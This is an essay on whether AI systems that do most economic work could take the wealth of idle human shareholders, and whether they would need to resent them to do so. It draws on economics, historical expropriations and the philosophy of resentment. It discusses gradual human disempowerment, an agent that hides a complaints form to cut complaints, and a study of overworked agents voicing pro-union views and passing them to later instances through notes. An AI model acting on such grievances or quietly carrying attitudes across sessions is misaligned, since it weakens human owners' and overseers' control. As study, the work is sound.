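# Could AI systems press claims on the wealth of idle human owners, with or without resentment?

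## Idle owners, rents and the comparison with fallen aristocracies

Most working-age adults today live on wages. The question of whether AI systems could press claims on human wealth concerns a different economy, in which machines do nearly all productive work and people live on shares, land and state transfers. Some writers on AI think this would be close to the best available outcome, since humans would grow richer without having to work. Others compare people in that economy to landed aristocrats, who kept their incomes for a time after they had stopped doing much that anyone needed, then lost their power and in many cases their property.

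### From wages to returns

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century. Most of the rest goes to capital, meaning everything productive besides labour. The essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why this split has been so steady and why advanced AI could end it. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and labour becomes more valuable.

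Capital's share of income is rK/Y, where K is the amount of capital, r is what a unit of it earns in a year, and Y is total income. While production needs human workers, doubling K can push r down by more than half, so that owners as a group earn less than before. If robots can do the workers' jobs, K can keep growing while r barely falls, and capital's share climbs towards 1. But if people still want important things that only humans can supply, labour remains a bottleneck, spending shifts towards those things, and labour's share may even rise.

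Humans would enter such an economy with unequal shares of capital. According to the same essay, about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to a robot factory. Land would not support everyone either, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Much of the population would therefore depend on transfers, which the state would have to fund from capital. These people are not strictly owners, but they share the owners' exposure because their income comes from the same returns.

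Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher way for this to go wrong, neither of which requires anyone to seize anything. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may even prosper, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

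### Terms

From here on, "rent" means income that someone receives for owning a thing rather than for present work, minus what it takes to keep the thing in use.

The definition covers dividends as well as payments for land and houses. If a woman inherits a flat, lets it for 1,200 euros a month and spends 300 of that on repairs, insurance and an agent, the remaining 900 euros count as rent. If she does the repairs herself, the part of the money that pays for her work does not count.

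An idle owner is a person or group that receives rents and performs no economic, military or governing function in return. A function is work that others depend on, such as producing, nursing, defending, judging or administering. The term is not a reproach and does not describe how busy someone is, so a retired bus driver who lives on a share fund is an idle owner even if his grandchildren fill his days.

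Shareholders are arguably never quite idle, because somebody has to save, but saving would not make them hard to replace. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that once capital drives growth, a lower saving rate means slower growth. But a family trust can reinvest dividends too, and in the essay, AI advisers choose the investments.

A claimant is a party that tries to get another's wealth or income for itself, by law, bargaining, politics or force. A brother who contests a will is a claimant. Expropriation is a narrower term for taking property without the owner's consent or full compensation, as when a council takes a garden for a road and pays half its value.

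An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. An agent asked to book a holiday in Lisbon, for example, compares flights, fills in the forms and pays. A misaligned agent pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. If a shop uses an agent to keep customers satisfied, the agent may instead aim to reduce the number of complaints and hide the complaints form. Competitive selection is the process by which systems that gain more customers, resources or copies become more common, whatever their motives. If landlords keep renewing whichever pricing program brings in the most money, most landlords will end up using that program, even if it has no goals.

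### The comparison as its proponents make it

Landowners entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, just as canals, railways and factories were about to need enormous investment. They were well placed to benefit, but within a century or two they had become minor players at best, through violence in some countries and peacefully in others. Proponents of the comparison put humans in the landowners' place, with AIs doing the productive work, and expect wealth to pass gradually to newcomers even if everyone obeys the law.

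Fernando Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) contains a harsher version. Borretti assumes, without claiming to prove it, that AI can do all cognitive and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply. He pictures society as a pyramid, with machines doing all the economic work at the base and the state at the top. The state enforces property rights and can therefore alter them. He asks of the thin layer of shareholders in between, "What's the middle for?"

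An older nobility could have answered the charge of idleness by saying that it supplied the army's officers. In Borretti's scenario, machines plan and fight the wars, run the companies and staff the government. The shareholders have only legal title to their shares, which pays out for as long as the state honours it. When a war threatens the state's survival, the state demands planes and factories. The owners sue, and the state arrests them and takes their shares. Production continues because the AI workforce goes back to work.

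Borretti expects readers to disagree with his view that the rich have little political power of their own. He also responds to the objection that states that respect property do better than states that confiscate it. He says this is true today because people create the wealth and will not work hard if they expect to lose it, but that aligned machines need no such assurance. *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws a gentler conclusion from the same economics, that a democracy could redistribute more once it no longer had to reward hard work and enterprise.

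The two essays differ on power. *Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests that real power may come from being necessary for production or from being able to cause destruction, and that people no longer needed for production might keep enough destructive power to demand a say in the laws. This would protect humans as citizens rather than as shareholders. The essay proposes that they use their say to tax capital heavily.

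The parallel is also imperfect. The landlords did not own the manufacturers who overtook them, but the AI systems that replace shareholders are also the shareholders' chief asset, at least at first. In Borretti's account of the shareholders' fall, the state claims their wealth and the AI systems take nothing for themselves.

### Replacement and resentment

In the story of the fallen aristocracy, other people could take over the owners' functions, and people resented the owners. Resentment is anger at a wrong that someone believes another has done to them or their group. The French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville linked the two conditions by attributing the hatred of nobles before 1789 to privileges they kept after they had stopped governing. In ordinary life, either condition can easily occur without the other. A village may loathe its only doctor and go on paying her, while few people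 resent a retired bus driver whose route somebody else now drives.

Developers build AI systems to take over human functions. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than humans in almost all of them, and those who resist the switch to lose out to those who make it. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives some idea of how far this has gone in paid desk work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, which took humans a median of 11.5 hours. Expert reviewers compare the machine's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

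In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of the freelance projects in the test. In the ranking of 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, according to the Dutch news report *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Anthropic did not report this figure itself. Only one model scored that high, and the runner-up reached 21.3%. The test also leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and assignments that run for months.

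The best-known figure for AI research is Anthropic's own estimate from September, reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, and found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

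Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

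AI looks less capable when it is tested on the work of whole jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that staff at their research organisation, Epoch AI, regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average, and work at that level still needs a person to finish it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the one that tops the freelance ranking, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than one would expect from benchmark charts.

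Machines are thus taking over functions quickly but far from completely, and nearly all these figures concern work at a computer. They do not measure whether a machine could command a regiment, sit as a judge or run a ministry, which is closer to what the old nobility did, so Borretti's machines that fight and govern remain an assumption.

A score for freelance work does not show whether AI systems could resent anyone. Late in his essay, Borretti writes that a superhuman machine with built-in obligations to humans would have cause to "blame and resent" its makers, but his argument about the shareholders does not depend on that passage.

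### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Three questions need separate answers: whether AI systems would resent human owners, whether they would take human wealth, and whether they would have to resent the owners to take it. A tenant can resent his landlord for thirty years and still pay on time. A pickpocket usually has nothing against the tourist he robs. A bailiff empties a house without anger and hands the proceeds to the bank. Obedient AI systems would play roughly the same role if a state used them to dispossess shareholders.

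The risk to human owners depends largely on whether AI systems would need to feel resentment to take their wealth. If revolts against owners succeeded only because anger made people act together at great personal risk, AI systems incapable of anger might leave human owners alone, however dispensable those owners had become. But if a badly chosen goal or a market that rewards acquisition can lead AI systems to do the same things, proof that they feel no resentment would do little to protect human property.

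## Whether resentment brought down idle owners in the past

The French nobility is the standard example of a class that fell because people hated it. Tocqueville gave the classic explanation in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856), better known in English as *The Old Regime and the Revolution*. He begins by asking why the Revolution, which set out to abolish what remained of feudalism, broke out in a country where little of it remained.

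As late as 1788, peasants in most German states could not leave their lord's estate or marry without his consent, and in some states they owed him up to three days of unpaid work a week. French peasants had been free to move, buy and sell for so long that nobody remembered when serfdom had ended. Only one or two eastern provinces in France still had traces of it.

### How a lighter burden drew more hatred

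Tocqueville's argument begins with land, which many French peasants owned well before 1789. He compared a few villages' tax returns from 1790 with their landholding rolls from his own day. Before the Revolution, these villages already had half, and often two-thirds, as many landowners as they did in his time. The English traveller Arthur Young thought that peasants held half the land in France.

These owners still had to pay a lord. A man who bought a field paid the lord a fee on the sale and then a yearly charge that he could never buy out. He paid a toll on the road and a due at the market, and he had to grind his wheat at the lord's mill and put up with the lord's game in his crops. He also paid a tithe to the Church.

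The lords gave the peasant almost nothing in return, because they had stopped governing. Parish officers assessed the taxes, repaired the church and built the schools. The peasants elected some of these officers, and the Intendant, the Crown's chief official in the province, appointed others. The lord did not supervise them, and Intendants told their deputies to regard him as only "the principal inhabitant" of the parish. Some nobles could still name judges, but the Crown had restricted this right so much that they valued it mainly for the income.

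The next premise is about what people will tolerate. Tocqueville writes that people in feudal times saw the nobility much as his own contemporaries saw the government. They paid the nobles and got public order, courts and help for the weak in return. Once someone else provided these services, the same payments began to look like a tax that one neighbour owed another.

According to this argument, peasants who still lived under their lord's administration would have accepted the dues as part of how the country worked. Tenants who owned no land would hardly have felt many of them, since a tenant farmer deducts the tithe from his rent. French peasants owned land and no longer lived under their lord's administration, so they hated charges that English country people barely noticed.

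Tocqueville's evidence comes from comparing countries. England kept many of the same dues as France, but its landowners still ran the countryside. In Prussia and Austria too, the lords still largely ran local administration. Revolutionary ideas spread fastest along the Rhine, in the German districts where peasants owned land and lived almost as freely as in France.

These contrasts fit the argument, but we cannot use them to separate its two causes. English landowners governed, and England also had few peasant owners left. Either fact could explain why it stayed calm, so it is hard to say how much hatred owners attract just by losing their function. This matters for AI because a system that owns nothing does not pay shareholders' dividends out of its own property, so it is more like Tocqueville's tenant than his French peasant.

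Hannah Arendt (1951), in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, turned the explanation into a general rule and left out the part about land. She thinks people obey or tolerate power, even oppressive power, because they sense that it is of some general use. Wealth without power lacks that justification. In her view, oppression and exploitation are never the main cause of resentment, but "wealth without visible function is much more intolerable", since it lacks even the relationship that an exploiter has with the people he exploits.

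Arendt retells Tocqueville rather loosely. In her version, once the nobles lose their privileges, including the privilege to exploit, people see them as parasites. In his chapter, the nobles lose their powers but keep their privileges, which still cost the peasants money. On Arendt's account, people could hate a rich man who took nothing from anyone, but on Tocqueville's, someone must be paying for his privileges.

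Arendt uses the rule to explain why antisemitism grew more violent as Jews in Western and Central Europe lost influence. She notes that when Hitler came to power, hardly any Jews were left in the German banks, where they had held key positions for over a century. The Dreyfus Affair likewise broke out after French Jews had almost disappeared from important posts. This is weak evidence about idle owners, since most German Jews worked for a living. It better illustrates how people can hate a group they wrongly see as useless.

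She also limits the rule, writing that the decline of European Jewry explains the persecution no better than the nobles' loss of power alone would explain the French Revolution.

### The officials who replaced the nobles and the peasants who hated them

In France, royal officials took over the nobles' functions, but other people resented the nobles. The king sent these officials, the Intendants and their deputies, to run the provinces, and nothing in Tocqueville's chapter suggests that they bore the nobles a grudge. Peasants hated the nobles, and so did townspeople whom noble privilege shut out of offices and honours. In 1789 and 1790 the revolutionaries got rid of the Intendants too.

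AI systems most resemble the Intendants, because somebody installs them to do work that owners or their employees used to do. Humans who own no shares could take the place of the angry peasants. If events then followed the French pattern, some people might take the wealth of others while AI systems went on administering the country.

Tocqueville's chapter explains why the hatred was so intense, but this does not show that the hatred caused the nobles' fall. The events of 1789 are some evidence that it did. That summer, peasants in many regions attacked manor houses and burned the records of what they owed, and on the night of 4 August the National Assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges.

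French peasants had hated feudal dues long before 1789. By then the Crown had run out of money, had called the Estates-General for the first time since 1614, and could no longer count on its troops. The peasants' anger explains how they used this opportunity better than it explains its timing.

The peasants also gained less land from the Revolution than people often suppose. Tocqueville looked through sale records for Church and noble estates and found that most buyers already owned land. The peasants' main gain was that they no longer owed dues on their own fields.

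### Discontent is common and revolts are rare

In the 1970s some sociologists built a general theory on this gap between anger and action. Most earlier work had assumed that any protest movement required shared grievances. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, pointed to several studies that had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they took part in collective action. They proposed to start their analysis with money, labour and organisation instead.

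McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume, quoting an earlier textbook, that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with ordinary supporters, provided the movement is well organised and backed by some established elite group. The textbook had called this assumption extreme. For some purposes McCarthy and Zald went further and held that organisers can define, create and manipulate grievances.

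One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. Although old people needed money for doctors, the pensioner groups that lobbied for the programme formed only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. A lobbying group set up by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them. Movements can also draw on outsiders who stand to gain nothing, such as the northern white liberals who joined the civil rights movement in the South.

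The theory addresses a problem that explanations based on anger tend to leave out. A revolt that ends the dues ends them for everybody, including the peasant who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to let others take the risk, however angry he is. Organisers therefore have to make joining easier or safer, or reward those who join.

McCarthy and Zald call their theory partial, and it rests mostly on American organisations of the left. Campaigning for a health bill is also very different from seizing an estate. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, tested a related idea on civil wars. They compared rebellion to murder, which takes both a motive and an opportunity, and asked which of the two distinguishes the countries where wars start.

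Their data cover 161 countries from 1960 to 1999 and include 79 civil wars. To count, a conflict had to cause at least 1,000 combat deaths a year, with both the government and an identifiable rebel organisation suffering at least 5% of them. Collier and Hoeffler divided the period into five-year episodes and estimated the probability p that a war would start in each. They used a logistic regression, which has the form

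ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is some characteristic of the country, and its b measures how far that characteristic shifts the odds of war.

Some of the characteristics stood for the opportunity to rebel, since rebels can extort money from exports of raw materials, hide in mountains, and recruit cheaply where young men have little schooling and few prospects. The characteristics that stood for grievance were ethnic and religious divisions, political repression, and inequality of income or land.

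Income averaged 1,645 dollars per head before wars, against 4,219 dollars in episodes that stayed peaceful. About 30% of boys were in secondary school before wars, against 44% in peaceful episodes. But income inequality hardly differed, with an average Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has it all) of 0.410 before wars and 0.406 otherwise. Land was distributed very slightly more equally where wars broke out.

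In the regressions, schooling had a coefficient of −0.025 per percentage point, so ten more boys in every hundred at secondary school would multiply the odds of war by e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. Neither measure of inequality came close to statistical significance. The opportunity models fit the data better on a rough measure called pseudo-R², with values between 0.22 and 0.25, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for the grievance models.

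A statistical test meant to choose between the opportunity and grievance models did not reject either in favour of the other. Repression clearly raised the risk of war in the grievance model, but the effect disappeared when Collier and Hoeffler combined the two sets of variables. Removing the opportunity variables from the combined model made its fit much worse, while removing the grievance variables made no significant difference.

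Collier and Hoeffler also acknowledge that many of the measures can be read in two ways. Poverty makes recruits cheap to hire, but it can also make them bitter. A recent war leaves behind both weapons and hatred. To support the first reading of poverty, they cite the Russian civil war, in which the desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter. The recruits' political opinions were presumably the same in both seasons, but most of them were peasants who had a harvest to bring in.

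Collier and Hoeffler could not observe motives, and they say that rebels who want loot look the same in their data as rebels with an exaggerated sense of injustice. Their finding is about which countries have wars, so it doesn't rule out that all the rebels in those wars were furious.

Discontent may play the same part in revolts as oxygen does in fires. Dry timber and a dropped match explain why one barn burns and its neighbour does not, since both have oxygen, but neither would burn without it. If every human society has plenty of discontent, comparing societies cannot show what would happen without it, and AI systems that felt no resentment might be such a case.

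### Groups that fight, and serfs who rioted after they were free

Other political scientists think that Collier and Hoeffler used the wrong measures of grievance. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, object that a Gini coefficient measures inequality between individuals, while civil wars are mostly fought between organised groups. A country can have an ordinary Gini coefficient even if one group is far poorer than the rest. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, object similarly to the usual index of ethnic diversity, which leaves out whether a group has any share in power.

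Cederman and his co-authors started with 733 politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 states. They laid maps of each group's territory over a global grid of economic output from 1990 and added up the output there. They then divided the total by the group's population and compared this output per person with the national average. In Yugoslavia, for example, Slovenes and Croats came out well above the average and the Albanians of Kosovo far below it.

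A group counted as fighting if a rebel organisation claimed to act at least partly for it and a significant number of its members took part. In very unequal countries, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the average. Economic inequality and exclusion from political power each added to the risk of fighting.

This is good evidence that inequality between groups matters, but less direct evidence about resentment. Cederman and colleagues assume that people compare their group with others, grow resentful and then mobilise, but they measure only the inequality at the start and the war at the end. They leave it to others to explore whether inequality could lead to war without grievances. The economic data also have gaps. For Myanmar, they show little variation despite large differences between the centre and the periphery.

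Rich groups also fight, which does not fit well with the picture of the poor rising against idle owners. Members of a wealthy group may believe that the state is giving the gains from their success to poorer regions. Owners can therefore feel resentment as easily as claimants can, and in two of the historical cases below, the losing side took up arms.

Russia in the 1860s comes closer to the French story. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, studied peasant disturbances in the years around 1861, when Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs of private landowners. The reform did not cover peasants on state land, so they served as a comparison group. The study used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in unrest among these peasants from the change among former serfs over the same years. The difference should reflect the reform rather than a bad harvest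 or a rumour that affected both groups.

Unrest among the former serfs rose sharply after they became free. The reform had promised them land, but they had to pay for it over decades, and local nobles had much influence over which fields they got. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen attribute the unrest largely to disappointment with these terms and how the nobles carried them out. The former serfs had not suddenly become poorer than neighboring peasants, but their grievance at least partly explains who rioted and when.

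The peasants' anger was not enough to get them the nobles' land, though. Troops put down the riots, and the payments continued. Many landowners sold their estates over the following decades, and peasants seized most of the remaining ones in 1917 and 1918, half a century after the riots, when the monarchy had fallen and the army was collapsing.

### Owners who lost their wealth to someone else

The four cases in this table show that resentment from below is not the only thing that can bring down idle owners. In each case, the owners lost their property to someone other than the people below them. The cases come from very different societies and don't show how often this happens.

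| Case | Who performed the function | Who took the wealth | What moved them | Who felt aggrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries, 1536–1540 | Mostly the monks themselves, though reformers thought their prayers worthless | Henry VIII, then the buyers of the land | Money and control of the Church | Monks and many people in the north |
| Samurai stipends in Japan, 1873–1876 | A conscript army and salaried officials | The central government | The cost of the stipends | Former samurai |
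| The last Merovingian king, 751 | The mayor of the palace | The same mayor, Pepin | The wish to hold the royal title himself | Rival relatives of Pepin, for reasons of their own |
| Egypt, 1250 | Slave-soldiers known as mamluks | Mamluk officers | Fear for their posts and lives, and ambition | The mamluks beforehand, the old dynasty afterwards |

The English monasteries are the weakest example of idle owners. Monks prayed for the souls of the dead, gave alms and lodged travellers, and many people valued this work, though Protestant reformers did not. In 1529 the lawyer Simon Fish published a pamphlet that portrayed the clergy as idle thieves who had got hold of a third of the kingdom.

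So people did resent the monks, but the monks did not lose their land because of it. In 1536 an act of Parliament closed religious houses with incomes below 200 pounds a year. Over the next four years the king's commissioners pressed the larger ones to surrender, and the last did so in 1540. Henry VIII needed money and had recently made himself head of the English Church. His government sold or gave away more than half of the land before he died in 1547, much of it to gentry and nobles who were already well off.

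Before the seizure, royal visitors toured the monasteries to collect accusations of sexual misconduct, and the act of 1536 used such charges as its justification. These charges look much like the manufactured grievances McCarthy and Zald describe. The king's ministers could use the public's indignation without sharing it.

The largest revolt supported the monks. In October 1536 some 30,000 people in the north of England joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, whose aims included the return of the abbeys. Its leader, the lawyer Robert Aske, defended the monasteries partly because they gave alms to the poor. The rebels outnumbered the royal army sent against them but went home in December on the promise of a pardon and a parliament. When new revolts broke out in early 1537, the king had Aske and many others executed.

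The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, were more clearly idle, at least as soldiers. For centuries their lords had paid them stipends, mostly in rice, and after 1600 they had few wars to fight. Many worked as administrators, while others had little to do. When the new central government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it took over the stipends, which cost it about a third of its revenue. In 1873 it introduced conscription, and commoners began to do the fighting.

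At the end of that year the government taxed the stipends and let some holders cash them in. In 1876 it replaced all the stipends with government bonds, whether the holders agreed or not. For many holders, the interest was much less than their old income. The samurai got something in return, so this was milder than plain confiscation, but it was still expropriation in the sense used here.

Most of the men who took this decision were former samurai themselves, including Okubo Toshimichi of Satsuma, the most powerful of them. They wanted the money for an army and for industry. Japanese peasants did riot in these years, but against the government's conscription and land tax.

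As in England, armed resistance came from the losers. In 1877 Saigo Takamori, another Satsuma man and a former member of the government, led about 30,000 samurai in the Satsuma Rebellion. They had years of training and a strong sense of injustice, but a largely conscript army defeated them within eight months. A group of former samurai murdered Okubo in 1878, after the stipends had already ended.

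Childeric III, the last Merovingian king, comes closest to being an owner without a function. By the eighth century the mayors of the palace, originally the heads of the royal household, commanded the Frankish armies and ran the kingdom. From 737 they governed without a king for six years, until two of them, the brothers Carloman and Pepin, put Childeric on the throne in 743.

Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, describes the last Merovingian kings as long-haired men with a royal title who lived off one modest estate and travelled by ox-cart. He served the family that replaced them, so he had good reason to make them look ridiculous. But nobody seriously disputes that Pepin held the real power. In 751, with the pope's approval, Pepin had himself made king and sent Childeric to a monastery.

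Pepin did not need public anger against Childeric, and the surviving accounts record none. His opponents, including his half-brother Grifo, wanted a share of his family's power. Most of the royal wealth had already passed to the mayors over several generations. The crown remained, and taking it made Pepin's position easier to defend and to pass on to his sons.

In Egypt in 1250, unlike in the French case, the sultans had bought the men who replaced them, much as shareholders own AI systems. Al-Salih Ayyub, the last strong ruler of the Ayyubid dynasty, had bought large numbers of Turkish boys, trained them as cavalry and made them the core of his army. Such soldiers usually received their freedom when their training ended, but they remained tied to their master.

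Al-Salih died in November 1249, during a crusader invasion. His mamluks did much to defeat the crusaders over the following months, but his son Turanshah arrived from abroad with his own followers and began giving them the best positions. In May 1250 a group of mamluk officers killed him. They and their successors ruled Egypt and controlled the income from its land until 1517.

These soldiers believed that Turanshah was cheating them of their reward, and chroniclers report that he had also threatened some of them. But they were an elite regiment defending its position, and their grievance was not about the sultan's idleness. Even without anger, they would have had good reason to act before he could dismiss them.

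The losers resented the outcome more openly. An Ayyubid prince in Syria invaded Egypt to win it back for the dynasty, and the mamluks beat him in 1251. Two years later, Arab tribes in Egypt rebelled under a leader who claimed they had a better right to rule the country than slaves did.

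## What resentment is and whether AI systems show it

The French peasants, the samurai and the mamluks could all have named someone who had wronged them. An AI system that complained about human owners would similarly need to name someone who had wronged it before its complaint counted as resentment, because several other states look like resentment from the outside.

### Resentment and the states that resemble it

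If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help you or did it out of contempt, but you will normally resent it only if he acted out of contempt. Strawson (1962) uses this example in *Freedom and Resentment* to argue that people demand some goodwill or regard from those they deal with, and that resentment is a response to its absence rather than to the pain. Resentment doesn't require malice, since someone who hurts you because he takes no notice of your existence has also failed to show you regard.

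If you learn that the man who hurt your hand was pushed, you stop resenting him for the injury, though you still expect goodwill from him in future. If you learn that the person who hurt you is a small child or has severe delusions, you stop demanding goodwill in the usual way. Your hand hurts just as much in both cases, so resentment depends on a belief about another party, and it should weaken when that belief changes, even if nothing else does.

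Strawson's examples are mostly encounters between individuals, and they fit idle owners badly because someone like the retired bus driver with a share fund has not personally injured anyone. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) allows for a more impersonal target. Rawls says that people who resent having less than others must believe the others are better off because of unjust institutions or wrongful conduct, and must be prepared to show what the injustice or wrong is. So someone can resent the arrangement that pays the bus driver and still wish him well.

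A person can feel envy without such a belief. Rawls describes the envious person as hostile to another's good fortune even when it takes nothing from him, and as willing to accept a loss to make the other person worse off. The difference matters in politics because a well-known charge against egalitarians is that envy motivates them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on envy.

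Resentment involves a belief that someone has acted unfairly, which frustration, envy and conflicts of interest do not require. Suppose Ana and Ruth are nurses on the same ward, and Ruth earns more. Ana is frustrated if she can't pay her heating bill, even if nobody is at fault. She is envious if she simply hates that Ruth has more. If both want the only free day shift, their interests conflict, but they can stay on good terms. Ana resents the difference in pay if she thinks the ward manager favours Ruth because they are cousins. If she then learns that Ruth gets extra for working nights, her resentment ought to fade, but her frustration over the bill and the conflict over the shift would remain.

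In the same way, an AI system could compete with human owners for electricity, or fail at a task because they had cut its budget, without resenting them. Real cases will be less clear than the ward example. *Resentment and Assurance*, a philosophical chapter on the emotion, calls the vocabulary of emotions "somewhat rough and ready", so it describes the normal case instead of giving a strict definition.

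### Words, working states and feelings

An AI system might produce the words of a grievance, have an internal state that works like resentment, or feel resentment. People often treat these as the same thing, although each requires different evidence.

"Grievance-like behaviour" means any output or action by an AI system that has the form of a complaint of unfair treatment, whether or not the system feels anything. When the complaint is made in words, a transcript is enough to identify it. Such words don't necessarily signal a threat, since an actor playing Spartacus speaks them at every performance without endangering the theatre's owner.

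A functional counterpart of resentment in an AI system would have to do part of what resentment does in a person. It should arise when someone appears to wrong the system, be directed at that party, change what the system does next, and weaken if the party turns out to have a good excuse. Researchers can test for this by, for instance, giving the same refusal with and without a good reason and comparing how the system responds. They can also find a pattern of activity inside the model, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the behaviour changes. A pattern that appeared whenever a task was difficult, whoever was responsible, would be closer to frustration.

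Feelings are much harder to investigate. A language model learns from human text, so it can describe hurt feelings fluently whether or not it has any, and its developers then train how it talks about itself. What it says about its feelings is therefore weak evidence either way. Evidence about its internal structure would help only if combined with a theory of which structures produce feelings, and researchers do not agree on one.

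Whether AI systems feel resentment matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but less for the safety of human property, because a state that works like resentment could guide a system's behavior without any feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emotions as syndromes of thoughts, feelings and motivations, among other things, and an AI system might have some of these parts and lack others.

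### Agents whose manager is never satisfied

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, ran an experiment with Imas and Nguyen on whether bad working conditions change the political attitudes that AI agents express. His research lab, Free Systems, published it in February 2026 as *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*

They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four, and had it summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions:

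- **Work.** For half the agents, the manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times and heard only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".
- **Pay.** After the task, each agent learned how the four workers' credits compared. They were equal, or they depended on performance or a coin flip, or a system with a human operator got more.
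- **Manner.** The manager was either respectful and collaborative or curt and hierarchical.
- **Stakes.** Half the agents heard nothing about consequences, and the rest heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

This makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards every agent answered survey questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI systems. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

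The agents that had to keep revising expressed less faith in the system. Their answers changed most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished their tweets and opinion pieces from those of agents with easy work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also expressed more support for redistribution, unions and fair treatment of AI by companies, while the other two models did not.

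These shifts were small, at about 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.12 to 0.30 of a point. Hall and his co-authors point out that they look larger as Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average after repeated rejection − average after easy work) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary within each group. Sonnet had the largest d, −0.6, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. If Sonnet's shift was 0.30 of a point, then s was about half a point. In a survey of people, s reflects how much people differ from one another, but here it reflects how much repeated runs of the same model differ. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can therefore produce a large d with a small shift in its answers.

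The most important result for idle owners is that Hall and his co-authors found no big differences in attitudes according to how the agents were paid or treated. Attitudes differed little when a coin flip gave one worker more than another, which is a clear unearned advantage, or when the system with a human operator got extra credits, which is even closer to the complaint that humans collect what machines produce. Nor did it matter much whether the manager was respectful or curt, although on Strawson's account a lack of regard is what people resent.

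The pattern looks more like frustration than resentment, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two. A manager who rejects good work six times without giving a reason also shows the worker very little regard. The agents met the rejections over several rounds but learned about the pay only at the end, so the pay may just have been a weaker provocation. The rejected agents also had longer sessions, and length alone might shift a model's answers. Giving some agents six rounds of revision with a good explanation each time could test this. Even the human-operated system in the pay condition was a fellow worker, so no agent in the experiment worked for an owner who did nothing.

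A column in Mint describes the rejections and the threat of replacement together, then the agents' turn to Marx. Hall and his co-authors attribute the change to the repetitive work and do not single out the threat.

#### Notes to a later instance

A language model ordinarily forgets a session when it ends, so any attitude it picked up would be lost too. But many agents keep files of lessons for later use. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall and his co-authors asked agents to write a short note to a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting, then gave the notes to new agents with easy work. On average, the new agents' answers shifted in the same direction as those of the overworked agents that wrote the notes.

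The notes nearly always described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". It also advised a future worker that found no way to raise a complaint to guard against frustration and "simply execute the task as given", which might reassure an owner worried about resistance.

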